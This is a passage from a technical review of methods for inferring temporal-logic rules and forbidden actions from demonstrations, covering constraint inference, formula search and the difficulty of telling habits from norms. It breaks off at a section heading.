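*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) narrowed the search by fixing the form of the formula in advance. Every candidate formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause requires a condition to always hold, a subtask to eventually be completed, or one subtask to come before another. The researchers supply the propositions and subtasks, and the program infers which clauses apply.

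The program infers the formula using Bayes' theorem. The probability of a formula given the recordings is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the recordings under that formula. The prior includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with a probability of 0.8, and draws the ordering clauses from a random arrangement of the subtasks. The probability of the recordings is calculated in a way that favours strict formulas. The clauses of a formula with n clauses can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, so a recording that satisfies all of them is stronger evidence when n is larger. Each recording that satisfies the formula therefore multiplies its odds by 2 for every additional clause. A recording that breaks the formula lowers its odds enough to cancel four that satisfy it. The program then draws 10,000 samples from the resulting distribution over formulas.

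Shah and colleagues tested this first on a software agent that visited points on a map while avoiding threats. When three of the five points had a fixed order and the other two did not, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. The searches took 10 minutes on average with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

They then recorded people setting a dinner table, in one of the field's few experiments with human demonstrators. A motion-capture system tracked the demonstrators' wrists and eight pieces of tableware in 71 demonstrations. The true rule was to place the required pieces, stack the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, and keep clear of a centrepiece. The program always found this rule with one prior over orderings, but with a more permissive prior it added a clause that the fork must go down before the spoon, which was true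 in all but four of the demonstrations.

Nobody had asked the demonstrators to place the fork first. They did it out of habit, which Malle and colleagues distinguish from following a norm, but the recordings didn't show the difference. Shah and colleagues point out that extra ordering clauses restrict the robot without causing it to do anything wrong. This is fair for a robot setting a table alone, but a robot that corrected people for putting the spoon down first would be enforcing a norm that doesn't exist.

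### Searching from strict rules to loose ones

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, criticized Kasenberg and Scheutz's method for being slow even on a world with two states and two actions. Their own score needs only two numbers per formula. One is d, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the other is r, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If d is at least as large as r, the score is

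d ln(d/r) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − r))

and otherwise it is zero. This measures how surprising the demonstrator's success rate would be if the actions were random. When every demonstration satisfies the formula, the score reduces to ln(1/r). A rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time then scores 0.69, one that it satisfies 1% of the time scores 4.61, and "always true" scores zero.

Computing d is easy, but r can take a lot of computation. To avoid most of this work, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidate rules in a lattice ordered by implication, with "false" at one end and "true" at the other. If one rule implies another, random actions cannot satisfy the stricter rule more often than the looser one. So when the same demonstrations satisfy several rules on one path through the lattice, the strictest of those rules must have the best score. The program starts at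 "false" and works towards looser rules, computing r only when more demonstrations satisfy a rule than satisfy each of its immediate predecessors.

In the paper's example, a robot on a coloured grid already knows that it must reach a charging tile and avoid lava. It has to learn a further rule, that after stepping in water it must dry off before charging. The demonstrations were five paths across the grid, made by a human operator in the paper's scenario. The program recovered exactly this rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, computing r for 172 of them. Checking every candidate would have taken about 5.5 times as long.

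The robot could then join the new rule to the old ones with "and". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a reward function learned by IRL for charging without touching lava. It worked on the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the best path under the same reward function led through the lava.

If any rule could be a candidate, preferring the strictest would select one that permits only the recorded paths. Limiting the search to a small set of candidates prevents this, so the result depends on the grammar the researchers used to generate those candidates.

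Two later papers extended the approach. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, encoded the MDP as a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure. This reduced the growth in computation time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, searched directly over automata, a class far too large to list, using a planner and a program that finds automata from labelled examples. They still needed a small set of propositions fixed in advance.

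### Learning from unnecessary effort

Most programs that learn temporal formulas need examples of both correct and incorrect behaviour, but it can be unsafe to ask someone to demonstrate a robot arm spilling drinks or hitting obstacles. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) instead assumes that demonstrators don't waste effort, so if someone takes a longer route than necessary, a rule probably forbids the shorter one.

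The program proposes a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy. A planner then searches for a trajectory that satisfies the same formula but scores much better on a measure such as path length. If it finds one, the formula is too weak, since a sensible demonstrator with only that rule to follow would have taken that trajectory instead. The program adds the trajectory to a list of examples that the right formula must exclude, then proposes another formula. When no formula of the current length works, it allows a longer one. This reasoning resembles constraint inference, where the learner already knows the demonstrator's goal.

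The demonstrations need not be perfect. The researchers set a tolerance δ, and the program rejects a formula only if the planner finds a plan whose cost is lower than the demonstrator's cost divided by 1 + δ. The program can also learn where a proposition is true, such as how far the region around a cup extends, but it must be given the number of propositions.

In one of Chou and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, their program learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the shortest route passed them in that order anyway. In a second building, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and the program could infer the missing rule from the extra distance. CleaningWorld's three identical recordings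 lacked this kind of variation.

In a harder test, a person demonstrated twice in virtual reality how a seven-jointed robot arm should prepare a drink. The arm had to press the button on a tap, grasp a cup, and carry it to a customer without tilting it. With δ set to 0.7, a formula failed if the planner could satisfy it for less than about 59% of a demonstration's cost. The first two candidates allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button, and both failed. The third was the intended rule. Each round took 30 minutes. For a simulated quadrotor surveying a building, the program took 44 minutes to learn the rule, the regions and the weights in the cost function together. The four demonstration flights were apparently computed by software. With only one flight, the program confused the building with one of the places to visit, but adding a second corrected this.

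Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the shortest consistent formula if the planner always finds a trajectory with a lower objective value when one exists, the demonstrations are locally optimal, and the true rule is among the candidates. Their planner for robots with complicated dynamics does not meet the first condition, though it worked well in the tests.

Both arm demonstrations happened to pass through a region unrelated to the task, and the program rightly left it out of the formula because passing through it took no extra effort. The same assumption about effort means that the method will miss any norm that takes no extra effort to follow, such as keeping to the right in a wide corridor.

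### Speed and scale in 2025 and 2026

The search has become much faster, mostly through research on software verification. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey, distinguishes methods that hand the whole problem to a general-purpose logic solver from methods that enumerate formulas in a targeted way. The enumeration methods can handle larger problems but usually do not guarantee finding the shortest formula.

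*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes BOLT, a fast enumerator of formulas. BOLT uses a version of LTL for finite recordings, which defines truth at the last step and so needs no assumption about what happens afterwards. For each formula and recording, it stores a row of bits, one per step, showing whether the formula is true of the part of the recording that starts at that step. BOLT applies "next" by shifting the row one place, and it computes "and" and "or" bit by bit. If two formulas have the same bits on all recordings, the data cannot distinguish them, so BOLT keeps only one.

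Even so, listing all formulas soon becomes impractical beyond size 8. BOLT then switches to combining the stored formulas, using only "and" and "or", to separate the good recordings from the bad. Bathie and colleagues report that BOLT was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of the benchmarks, and that its formulas were at least as short in 98% of cases. They assembled more than 15,000 learning tasks to compare such tools. Scarlet, previously the leading tool, is unreliable above size 15.

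The care robot's consent norm has 15 symbols, and Kasenberg and colleagues thought in 2018 that finding it would take a long time. It splits into two halves of roughly eight symbols each, one about giving care and one about withholding it. Each half is near the limit of what BOLT can enumerate, and the second stage could join them. This estimate is based only on the formula's length, but it suggests that the size of such norms is no longer the main obstacle.

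A more serious obstacle is that BOLT needs recordings of bad behaviour, which people who follow the norms don't supply. Recordings of random behaviour are a poor substitute because some will comply with the norms by chance. The lower-effort trajectories that Chou and colleagues' planner finds might serve as examples of bad behaviour, if the assumption about effort is right.

Real recordings also contain errors. A microphone may miss a patient's "no", and a single wrong label can rule out the correct formula in any method that requires a perfect fit. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a program that groups each recording with possible alternatives that differ from it in a few labels, then searches for the shortest formula that fits at least one recording in each group. When the recordings were uncertain,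 the program recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did.

Where outcomes depend on chance, as on a slippery floor, even a careful robot sometimes falls, so "never fall" will not be true of all its recordings. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) instead learn rules with a probability threshold, such as "with a probability above 0.76, never fall into a hole". Their tool, PriTL, takes one set of models of agents behaving well and another of agents behaving badly. It lists formulas in order of size and computes the exact probability that each model satisfies each formula, using the product of the model with an automaton. It accepts a formula if the lowest probability among the good models exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, and sets the threshold halfway between the two.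 If no single formula passes, it tries combinations of formulas.

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on a simulated frozen lake with two campsites and several holes, where an agent often slips sideways. PriTL's inputs were models of software agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, ten agents had learned to reach a campsite without falling into a hole, and ten had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL returned the rule about holes in 1.8 seconds and left out the campsite because both groups went there. The slowest of these tests took 24 seconds. PriTL requires a complete probabilistic model of each agent, which nobody has for a person. It therefore cannot be used to compare people who respect a norm with people who share their goal but ignore the norm, although that comparison would be a good way to isolate the norm.

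PriTL also returned incomplete rules. In another test, the task was to visit campsite a and then campsite b, and the bad models were poorly trained agents attempting the same task. With ten models, PriTL learned only that a good agent very probably reaches b. With more models, up to 60, it also learned that the agent very probably reaches a. It never learned that a has to come first, because the simpler rule already separated the well-trained agents from the others.

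## How can a known goal reveal what a demonstrator treats as forbidden?

Chou and colleagues' program learned rules from detours that a sensible demonstrator would not have made without those rules. A learner that knows the demonstrator's goal can go further, because it can work out how someone with the same goal and no restrictions would behave. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, gives the example of two bridges, with a lion on the lower one. An observer who doesn't know about the lion but sees an expert take a longer route to avoid the lower bridge can conclude that the bridge is off limits for some reason.

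In constraint inference, the learner starts with a model of the world and a reward function for the task, and looks for a set of forbidden states or actions that would explain why the demonstrator did not earn more reward. The inferred constraints describe what the demonstrator avoids, but not the reasons for avoiding it.

### How much ten detours prove

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on this inference with the maximum-entropy model of behaviour. The model assumes that people usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ depends exponentially on its total reward R(ξ):

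P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise

C is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, and Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all the trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues the goal. At β = 0 all allowed trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator gets closer to optimizing perfectly. The formula is exact only if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.

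Suppose that hospital porters can reach a ward in 4 steps through the day room or in 6 steps around it. Each step costs 1, and β is 1. Without any constraint, the probability that a porter goes around is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

If the day room is allowed, the probability that ten porters, acting independently, all go around it is 0.12^10, or about 6 in 10 billion. If the room is forbidden, going around is the only option, so the probability is 1. Recordings of ten porters all going around are therefore more than a billion times more likely if the room is forbidden than if it is allowed.

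### Choosing what to forbid

The reward function and the recordings are fixed, so a constraint can improve the fit only by making Z(C) smaller. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability mass while allowing every recorded trajectory. Without further limits, this rule forbids everything that nobody was seen doing, as Scheutz and Little's supermarket search did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that prevents this by subtracting a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

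Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids the problem by adding one small constraint at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action, or a single feature of the surroundings, such as a wet floor. The algorithm is "greedy", meaning that it takes the best candidate in each round without looking ahead:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. Compute how the demonstrator would behave under the current constraints and, for every candidate, what share of trajectories would run into it at least once.
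3. Discard the candidates that occur in any recording, and pick the one with the largest share.
4. Compute how much this constraint would bring the model's predictions closer to the recordings. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop. Otherwise, add the constraint and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood because it does not depend on the number of recordings. In the hospital, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, without a constraint and 0 when the day room is forbidden. This drop is much larger than their threshold of 0.1.

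Suppose there is also a 9-step route through the basement, which no porter took. Once the day room is forbidden, the model predicts that a porter will use the basement about 5% of the time. Forbidding the basement too would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, so the program stops and leaves it allowed. Porters would rarely go that way even if it were allowed, so its absence from the recordings is unsurprising.

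A greedy search can miss the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints it chooses rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The test used a simulated 9-by-9 grid and 100 demonstrations that software sampled from the true model. The algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, and all of them were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm's predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

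In the other test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and derived the reward function from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that something was in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but enough to make a path through the others unlikely. It also marked three cells that were free.

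### From forbidden pairs to readable rules

Each forbidden pair is already a small logical formula. If the day room is forbidden, the formula is G ¬inDayRoom, and a planner can apply it by removing every action that leads there. But hundreds of such formulas are hard for a person to check, and they apply only to the building where the program learned them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same likelihood problem but represents the constraints with a neural network. The network works in large and continuous worlds but is no easier to read.

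*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) used inductive logic programming (ILP) to turn the pairs into general rules. An ILP program receives positive examples, negative examples, background facts and a description of the rules it may consider. It searches for rules that, together with the background facts, allow every positive example and exclude every negative one. The positive examples come from observed behaviour and the negative ones from constraint inference.

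Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), which includes this work, describes a program that alternates between identifying forbidden state-action pairs and learning rules from them. The program first works out how an agent would pursue the goal under the current constraints. Among the pairs that appear in no recording, it marks the one this agent would use most often as forbidden. ILASP, an ILP system, then looks for rules that exclude the forbidden pairs and allow the recorded ones. The program adds every pair these rules exclude to the forbidden list and starts the next round. A good rule covers many pairs, so the program needs fewer rounds than it would without rules.

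In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the method learned a single rule:

:- V1 < V2; on(V1, V2).

A rule that starts with ":-" has no conclusion and means its conditions must never all be true at once. The disks are numbered from largest to smallest, so this rule forbids putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The method learned 13 rules at a simulated road junction with traffic lights. Nine keep cars on the road, and four make cars stop at a red light. At a junction without lights, it learned seven rules, including one that a car must wait if another is coming from the right. The drivers were the built-in car controllers of SUMO, a traffic simulator, although the paper's abstract describes learning from human trajectories.

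Baert then gave the rules to agents learning to cross the junctions by trial and error, and removed every action the rules excluded. The table shows the probability that an agent broke at least one traffic rule, averaged over 400 agents.

| What the agent received | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority to the right, during training | Priority to the right, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
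| Nothing | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Forbidden pairs only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Learned rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents in the second row received the pairs from the same number of rounds but no rules, so their results show how much the generalization mattered. The zeros show that the rules were strict enough, but with few recordings they were too strict. For example, if every recorded car happened to arrive at a green light, the program could generate a rule that a car must never stand at a red light.

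The rules also worked at a new junction that combined both situations. The only change needed was to redefine terms such as "before the junction" for the new map. Agents with both sets of rules broke none, while agents without rules had a 22% probability of breaking at least one during training. Agents with only one set also broke no rules after training, partly because the experiment penalized violations, which let them learn the missing rules by trial and error.

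People supplied the background facts, the range of possible rules, and the vocabulary, including a proposition for "car on the right". Baert argues that readable rules let people check whether the program has picked up bad behaviour from the recordings. Missing prohibitions would be harder to catch this way. If some recorded drivers ran red lights, the program would fail to learn the rule against it, and the person checking would have to notice that the rule wasn't there.

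A follow-up, *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023), extracted a readable rule about positions in a continuous space. The region the rule excluded had an overlap of 0.86 with the true forbidden region, where 1 is a perfect match. The demonstrators were again software agents.

### A contest between a rule-finder and a goal-seeker

Baert's rules apply to one moment at a time, so they cannot express that a robot must wait for consent before touching someone. Cho and colleagues' method, inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), uses a game between two programs to infer rules with temporal operators.

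Cho and colleagues alternate between two programs. The first searches for a formula, scoring each candidate by the share of the second program's past trajectories that violate it. The score drops to zero if any demonstration violates the formula. The search is genetic, like Kasenberg and Scheutz's, but it also favours small formulas and adjusts thresholds such as the minimum distance from an obstacle. The second program learns by trial and error to earn as much task reward as possible while satisfying the latest formula. If it finds a behaviour that earns high reward but that no demonstrator used, the first program can search for a formula that forbids it. After several rounds, Cho and colleagues keep the formula that led the second program to act most like the demonstrator.

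Comparing demonstrators with an agent that pursues the same goal improves on Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random agents, because such an agent breaks mainly the rules that make its goal harder to reach, while a random agent breaks almost any demanding rule.

The method had to learn four rules in simulation:

- In a navigation task, always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching a green one.
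- In another navigation task, visit a red, a green and a blue area in that order.
- When wiping a surface with a roller, press firmly between two marked points and stay off the surface elsewhere.
- When pushing a peg into a shallow hole, keep the peg in contact with the gripper until it is fully inserted, and with the hole once it has tilted past a certain angle.

Cho and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for each navigation rule and 100 for each of the others, apparently all produced by software. They compared ILCL with three methods that learn constraints without memory and two that learn rewards in several layers. ILCL had the lowest violation rates in training. In new surroundings, the other methods broke the rules in more than 85% of trajectories, except that one broke them less often when wiping, often because it got stuck at the start.

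ILCL's violation rate in the new peg tasks was 63.3%, probably mostly because the agent traded compliance with the formula against reward, rather than because the learned rules failed to transfer. When Cho and colleagues looked only at trajectories that fully satisfied one of the learned peg formulas, just 11.2% broke the true rule. A whole trajectory also counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at a single time step, and most of the violations were slight.

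The training holes had been tilted by at most 10 degrees, but the real robot arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. It needed four hours of practice for each angle. Cho and colleagues present these as demonstrations and don't report success rates.

### Imagining the misbehaviour

In most of these methods, the learner has to try out forbidden behaviour to find out what the demonstrators avoided. This is harmless in a simulator but can cause harm in a hospital. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) describes a method that uses only hypothetical forbidden behaviour.

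The program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and predicts what would have happened. If the changed stretch would have earned more reward than the real one, including an estimate of later rewards, the program keeps it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct under ideal conditions. If the demonstrator's trajectory is the best one allowed and the predictions are accurate, any better alternative must break a constraint somewhere.

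The method also infers constraints from the demonstrations themselves. If a demonstrator could have increased the reward by moving slightly in some direction but did not, a constraint must be blocking that direction. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions from optimization theory express this as a balance between the reward for moving and the constraint that blocks the move. A neural network learns to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions while classifying the imagined examples as forbidden.

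All the tests used software demonstrators. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the network learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones. The best competing method achieved 0.43, even though it also had recordings of agents that may have broken the constraints. In five tasks with simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the same competitor.

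For norm learning, the method is useful as a source of bad examples, which a fast formula search such as BOLT could use. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and their method produces a neural network that people cannot read as an explicit rule. It also needs a known reward function, and its predictions may be poor far from the demonstrations.

### Other reasons to go the long way around

All of this depends on the learner having the right goal. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* assumes a known reward function in its problem definition. Baert relaxes this requirement slightly by treating the states where recordings end as the goals. But people usually want several things at once. A carer who takes the long way to the kitchen may be doing so to look in on a patient, but a program that treats reaching the kitchen as the only goal will infer that the short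 way is forbidden.

The hospital example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the day room is allowed but draughty, and porters dislike the draught as much as five extra steps. Going through the room then counts as 9 steps instead of 4. Each porter goes around with probability 0.95, and ten porters all do so with probability about 0.6. A ban now explains the recordings only 1.6 times better than the draught does. It looked a billion times better before because we compared it with the assumption that porters had no reason to avoid the room.

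A habit can look even more like a ban. If porters always go around because they were shown that route on their first day, more recordings of the same trip will only make the program more certain that the direct route is forbidden. Lengthening the detour would be more informative, since a porter who merely prefers the long way will probably give it up when it becomes long enough. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that chooses where demonstrations start and end. It selects trips expected to press against the part of the boundary it is least certain about, and it located obstacles more accurately than a program that chose trips at random. Such a program could also request trips with increasingly long detours, although a strong habit might survive this, and people do break norms when following them becomes difficult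 enough.

In their experiment with the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry also had recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so habits common to both situations became part of the reward function and were not mistaken for constraints. A researcher could similarly test for a norm by recording people passing a bedroom when the resident is awake and when the resident is asleep. A difference between the two sets of recordings would be better evidence of a norm than any number of recordings made only while the resident is asleep.

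The demonstrator must also be good at the task. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, a porter has a 45% chance of going around even without a ban, and the probability of ten detours is about 3 in 10,000. That is still strong evidence of a ban, but much weaker than the 6 in 10 billion when β is 1. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of imperfect demonstrations when they gave their program the form of a constraint and used it to estimate only the position of a boundary. For one simulated robot, the estimate was −2.98, when the true value was −3. For another, the estimate was −2.05, which the researchers link to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* presents a method for demonstrations that may be suboptimal, but fast inference still requires knowing the agent's objective in advance.

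Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, explain that when a demonstrator departs from the expected behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner adds the avoided states to the forbidden set, which becomes too large. They call the result conservative, which is a fair description for a robot avoiding a wall. The error is more harmful when learning norms, because a robot that has wrongly learned that a room is forbidden may fail to go through it to fetch help.

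Even with a perfect demonstrator, a program may learn something other than the rule people have in mind. Yang and Sibai report a proof by Qadri and colleagues that ideal constraint learning identifies the states from which a failure can no longer be prevented, as well as the failure itself. A program that watches careful drivers would learn to avoid driving so fast and so close to someone that braking can't prevent a collision. A safety system needs this limit, but the limit depends on the car's brakes. It would be wrong for a car with better brakes, although the rule "do not hit anyone" would still apply.

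### Walls, engines and speed limits

These programs have mostly learned about physical obstacles and how to handle objects. The traffic rules are the closest to a norm of anything they have learned.

| Study | What was forbidden or required | Kind of constraint | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry, grid | Certain cells, moves and features | Invented | Software |
| Scobee and Sastry, walking | Crossing an obstacle | Physical | 16 people |
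| Baert and colleagues | Misplacing disks; driving off the road, through red lights or without giving way | Game rules and traffic rules | Simulated drivers in the traffic tests |
| Cho and colleagues | Entering areas too early; losing contact with a surface | Task and physical | Apparently software |
| Yang and Sibai | Hitting an obstacle or the ground; unsafe pendulum positions | Physical | Software |
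| Qiu and colleagues | Entering an obstacle | Physical | Apparently software, partly with a real arm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entering parts of a maze; crossing limits on position or movement | Physical | Software |

The only human demonstrators in the table were walking around a visible object. The object physically blocked their path, and no social rule required them to avoid it. The simulated drivers obeyed rules that real communities enforce, but only because programmers had written those rules into them. The driving experiment therefore shows that the method can recover traffic rules from consistent behaviour, but not that human driving is consistent enough for this.

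The model represents all these constraints the same way, as missing state-action pairs. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. A robot that learns from this car should treat the two limits differently. If it has a stronger engine, it can ignore the acceleration limit, but it should still obey the speed limit, which applies to every car on that road and may have exceptions, such as for ambulances. The robot can't tell the two kinds of limit apart from the recordings alone, so it needs that information from a person or another source.

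## What follows from the fact that a demonstrator never does something?

Constraint inference treats giving up a reward as evidence of a prohibition. A driver who never exceeds the speed limit, for example, gives up an earlier arrival. But most things people don't do would not have gained them anything. A carer who never opens a patient's letters may be respecting the patient's privacy, may have no interest in them, or may never have come across one during recording. Demonstrations contain only acceptable behaviour, so no recording shows a patient objecting to a carer opening a letter.

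Suppose a carer outside a patient's closed door can knock, wait or walk in, and in every recording the carer knocks. If carers follow the norms, knocking must be allowed. Each of the other two actions could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves four possible norms.

| Knock | Wait | Walk in | What the norm amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | forbidden | forbidden | Carers must knock |
| allowed | allowed | forbidden | Nobody may enter unannounced |
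| allowed | forbidden | allowed | Nobody may keep a patient waiting |
| allowed | allowed | allowed | No norm applies, and knocking is a habit |

All four possible norms fit the recordings, and they will fit any number of further recordings of carers knocking. Each additional unseen action doubles the number of possible norms, so ten unseen actions leave 1,024 for this one situation.

Sometimes a demonstrator leaves out an action because it would have been pointless. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) explains that in the recordings of people setting a dinner table, the pieces they put out depended on the food. A missing bowl meant the meal didn't call for one. The program could take this into account only because the researchers had given it propositions about which pieces each meal required.

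### Forbid whatever nobody did

Philosophers distinguish two defaults for actions that no known rule covers: "natural liberty", which permits them, and "residual prohibition", which forbids them. Scheutz and Little chose residual prohibition for their supermarket learner.

The program processes the recordings one at a time, updating its norms as needed. In the closed-door example, carers must knock until a recording shows one waiting, after which they may either knock or wait. Walking in stays forbidden until a recording shows someone doing it. The program never withdraws a permission, so new recordings can only loosen the norms.

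The demonstrator was a software shopper trained by trial and error, and such a shopper usually settles on one action per state. This is probably one reason the program found so many obligations in the task of walking to the baskets. More recordings of the same shopper would have removed few of these obligations, but a second shopper with different habits could have turned many of them into permissions.

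The restricted learner mastered this task much faster than an ordinary reinforcement learner, but that comparison leaves out the 2,500 rounds of training that the demonstrator needed. Human demonstrators would not need that training because they already know how to shop. The stronger argument for the restriction is that an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 norm violations in a single early round of practice on the full shopping task.

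Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning on the basket task. It took about 50 hours and recovered a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for each step, much like the demonstrator's own reward. They don't mention recovering the 50-point penalty for violations, which was the only part of the demonstrator's reward that concerned norms.

Obligations tied to grid squares are useless in a shop with a different layout, so a second algorithm looks for general rules. Scheutz and Little gave it two trajectories from a software shopper trained on the full task, one with chicken on the list and one with lettuce. The algorithm lists the places that both trajectories visited, in order, and checks which propositions changed between one shared place and the next. In both trajectories the shopper picked up a basket at one of these places, so the algorithm proposes F O holds(agent,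 basket), meaning that at some point the shopper ought to have a basket. It finds obligations to put food in the basket, to pay and to be at the exit in the same way. Because the algorithm can keep these obligations in order, a robot could explain its behaviour by saying that it had to pay before leaving.

The algorithm treats every change the trajectories share as an obligation. Paying is a norm, but putting food in the basket is just the purpose of the trip. A customer who finds nothing suitable and leaves with an empty basket has done nothing wrong, yet breaks the learned rule. The algorithm could not learn the difference from the two trajectories because both shoppers had come to buy food.

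The method also assumes that every action succeeds. If someone pushes the robot into a square that no demonstrator visited, every action there counts as forbidden, including the one that would take it back. As future work, Scheutz and Little suggest that the robot could try actions until it reaches a familiar state, fall back on the general rules, or consult a large general-purpose AI model about whether the new state breaks a norm.

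### Choose the strictest rule that fits

A program that searches for formulas can be cautious in a similar way by preferring the strictest one that fits. One reason is that, if carers choose at random among the allowed actions, the strictest norm makes the recordings most probable. For example, the probability that ten carers in a row knock is 1 if they must knock, 1/1,024 if they may also wait, and 1/59,049 if they may do any of the three actions. Shah and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, call this the size principle, and the 2018 table-setting program used a version of it. They report that the true rule was among that program's five most probable formulas after 30 demonstrations and came first after all 71.

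But people rarely choose at random, and the principle treats any consistent preference as a rule. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* reports that all 71 demonstrations came from six participants. A habit that a few of them shared, such as putting the fork down before the spoon, could therefore look like a requirement.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent language model, made a similar mistake in *NormGym*, a benchmark about learning a group's local rules. The researchers took eight norms that the model had learned perfectly and gave the other software agents a consistent but irrelevant habit, such as moving one step and then waiting one. The simulation still sanctioned only violations of the real norm. The model did as well as before on most of the norms but worse on the two about forbidden doors. In one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and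 right of way, and missed the restriction on the door.

To keep the strictest formula from allowing only the recorded sequences, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, limit its size. Their program looks for a formula φ that meets three conditions:

- φ is true of every recording.
- φ has at most n distinct parts.
- No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stronger, meaning that it implies φ without φ implying it.

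The search starts from the formula "always true". A logic solver then finds another formula that fits the recordings and the size limit. If the new formula is strictly stronger, it replaces the current one. If it allows some sequence that the current formula forbids, the program adds that sequence to a list of artificial bad examples, which later candidates must exclude. The search ends when no candidates are left. More than one formula can meet the conditions, because two formulas may each forbid something the other allows, but the program returns only one.

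Roy and colleagues acknowledge E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no program can be sure of eventually identifying every possible rule of this kind from positive examples alone. Examples of acceptable behaviour can show that a rule is too strict, but never that it is too loose. Limiting the size of the rules helps, because it leaves a finite number to choose from. The strictest rule that fits will then eventually be the right one, if the true rule is within the limit and the recordings come to include enough of the behaviour it permits. The second condition is harder to meet with human demonstrators, because people use only a small part of the freedom they have.

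Even with plentiful data, a program designed to prefer strict rules can miss prohibitions. Roy and colleagues took 12 common patterns of temporal rule and used software to generate 10,000 permitted sequences from each. The better of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the true one for only five patterns. For the other seven, the learned formula allowed something that the true rule forbids. The algorithm used a shortcut that does not guarantee a strictest formula, and each run was limited to 1,000 seconds.

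They also ran the program on 10,000 sequences from a simulated drone. One of the formulas it learned was that a change in yaw (the direction the drone points) always comes with a change in roll (its sideways tilt). This probably describes how the drone turns, and turning differently wouldn't be wrong. The method finds regularities whatever their cause, so someone still has to decide which are norms.

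### Add a written rule

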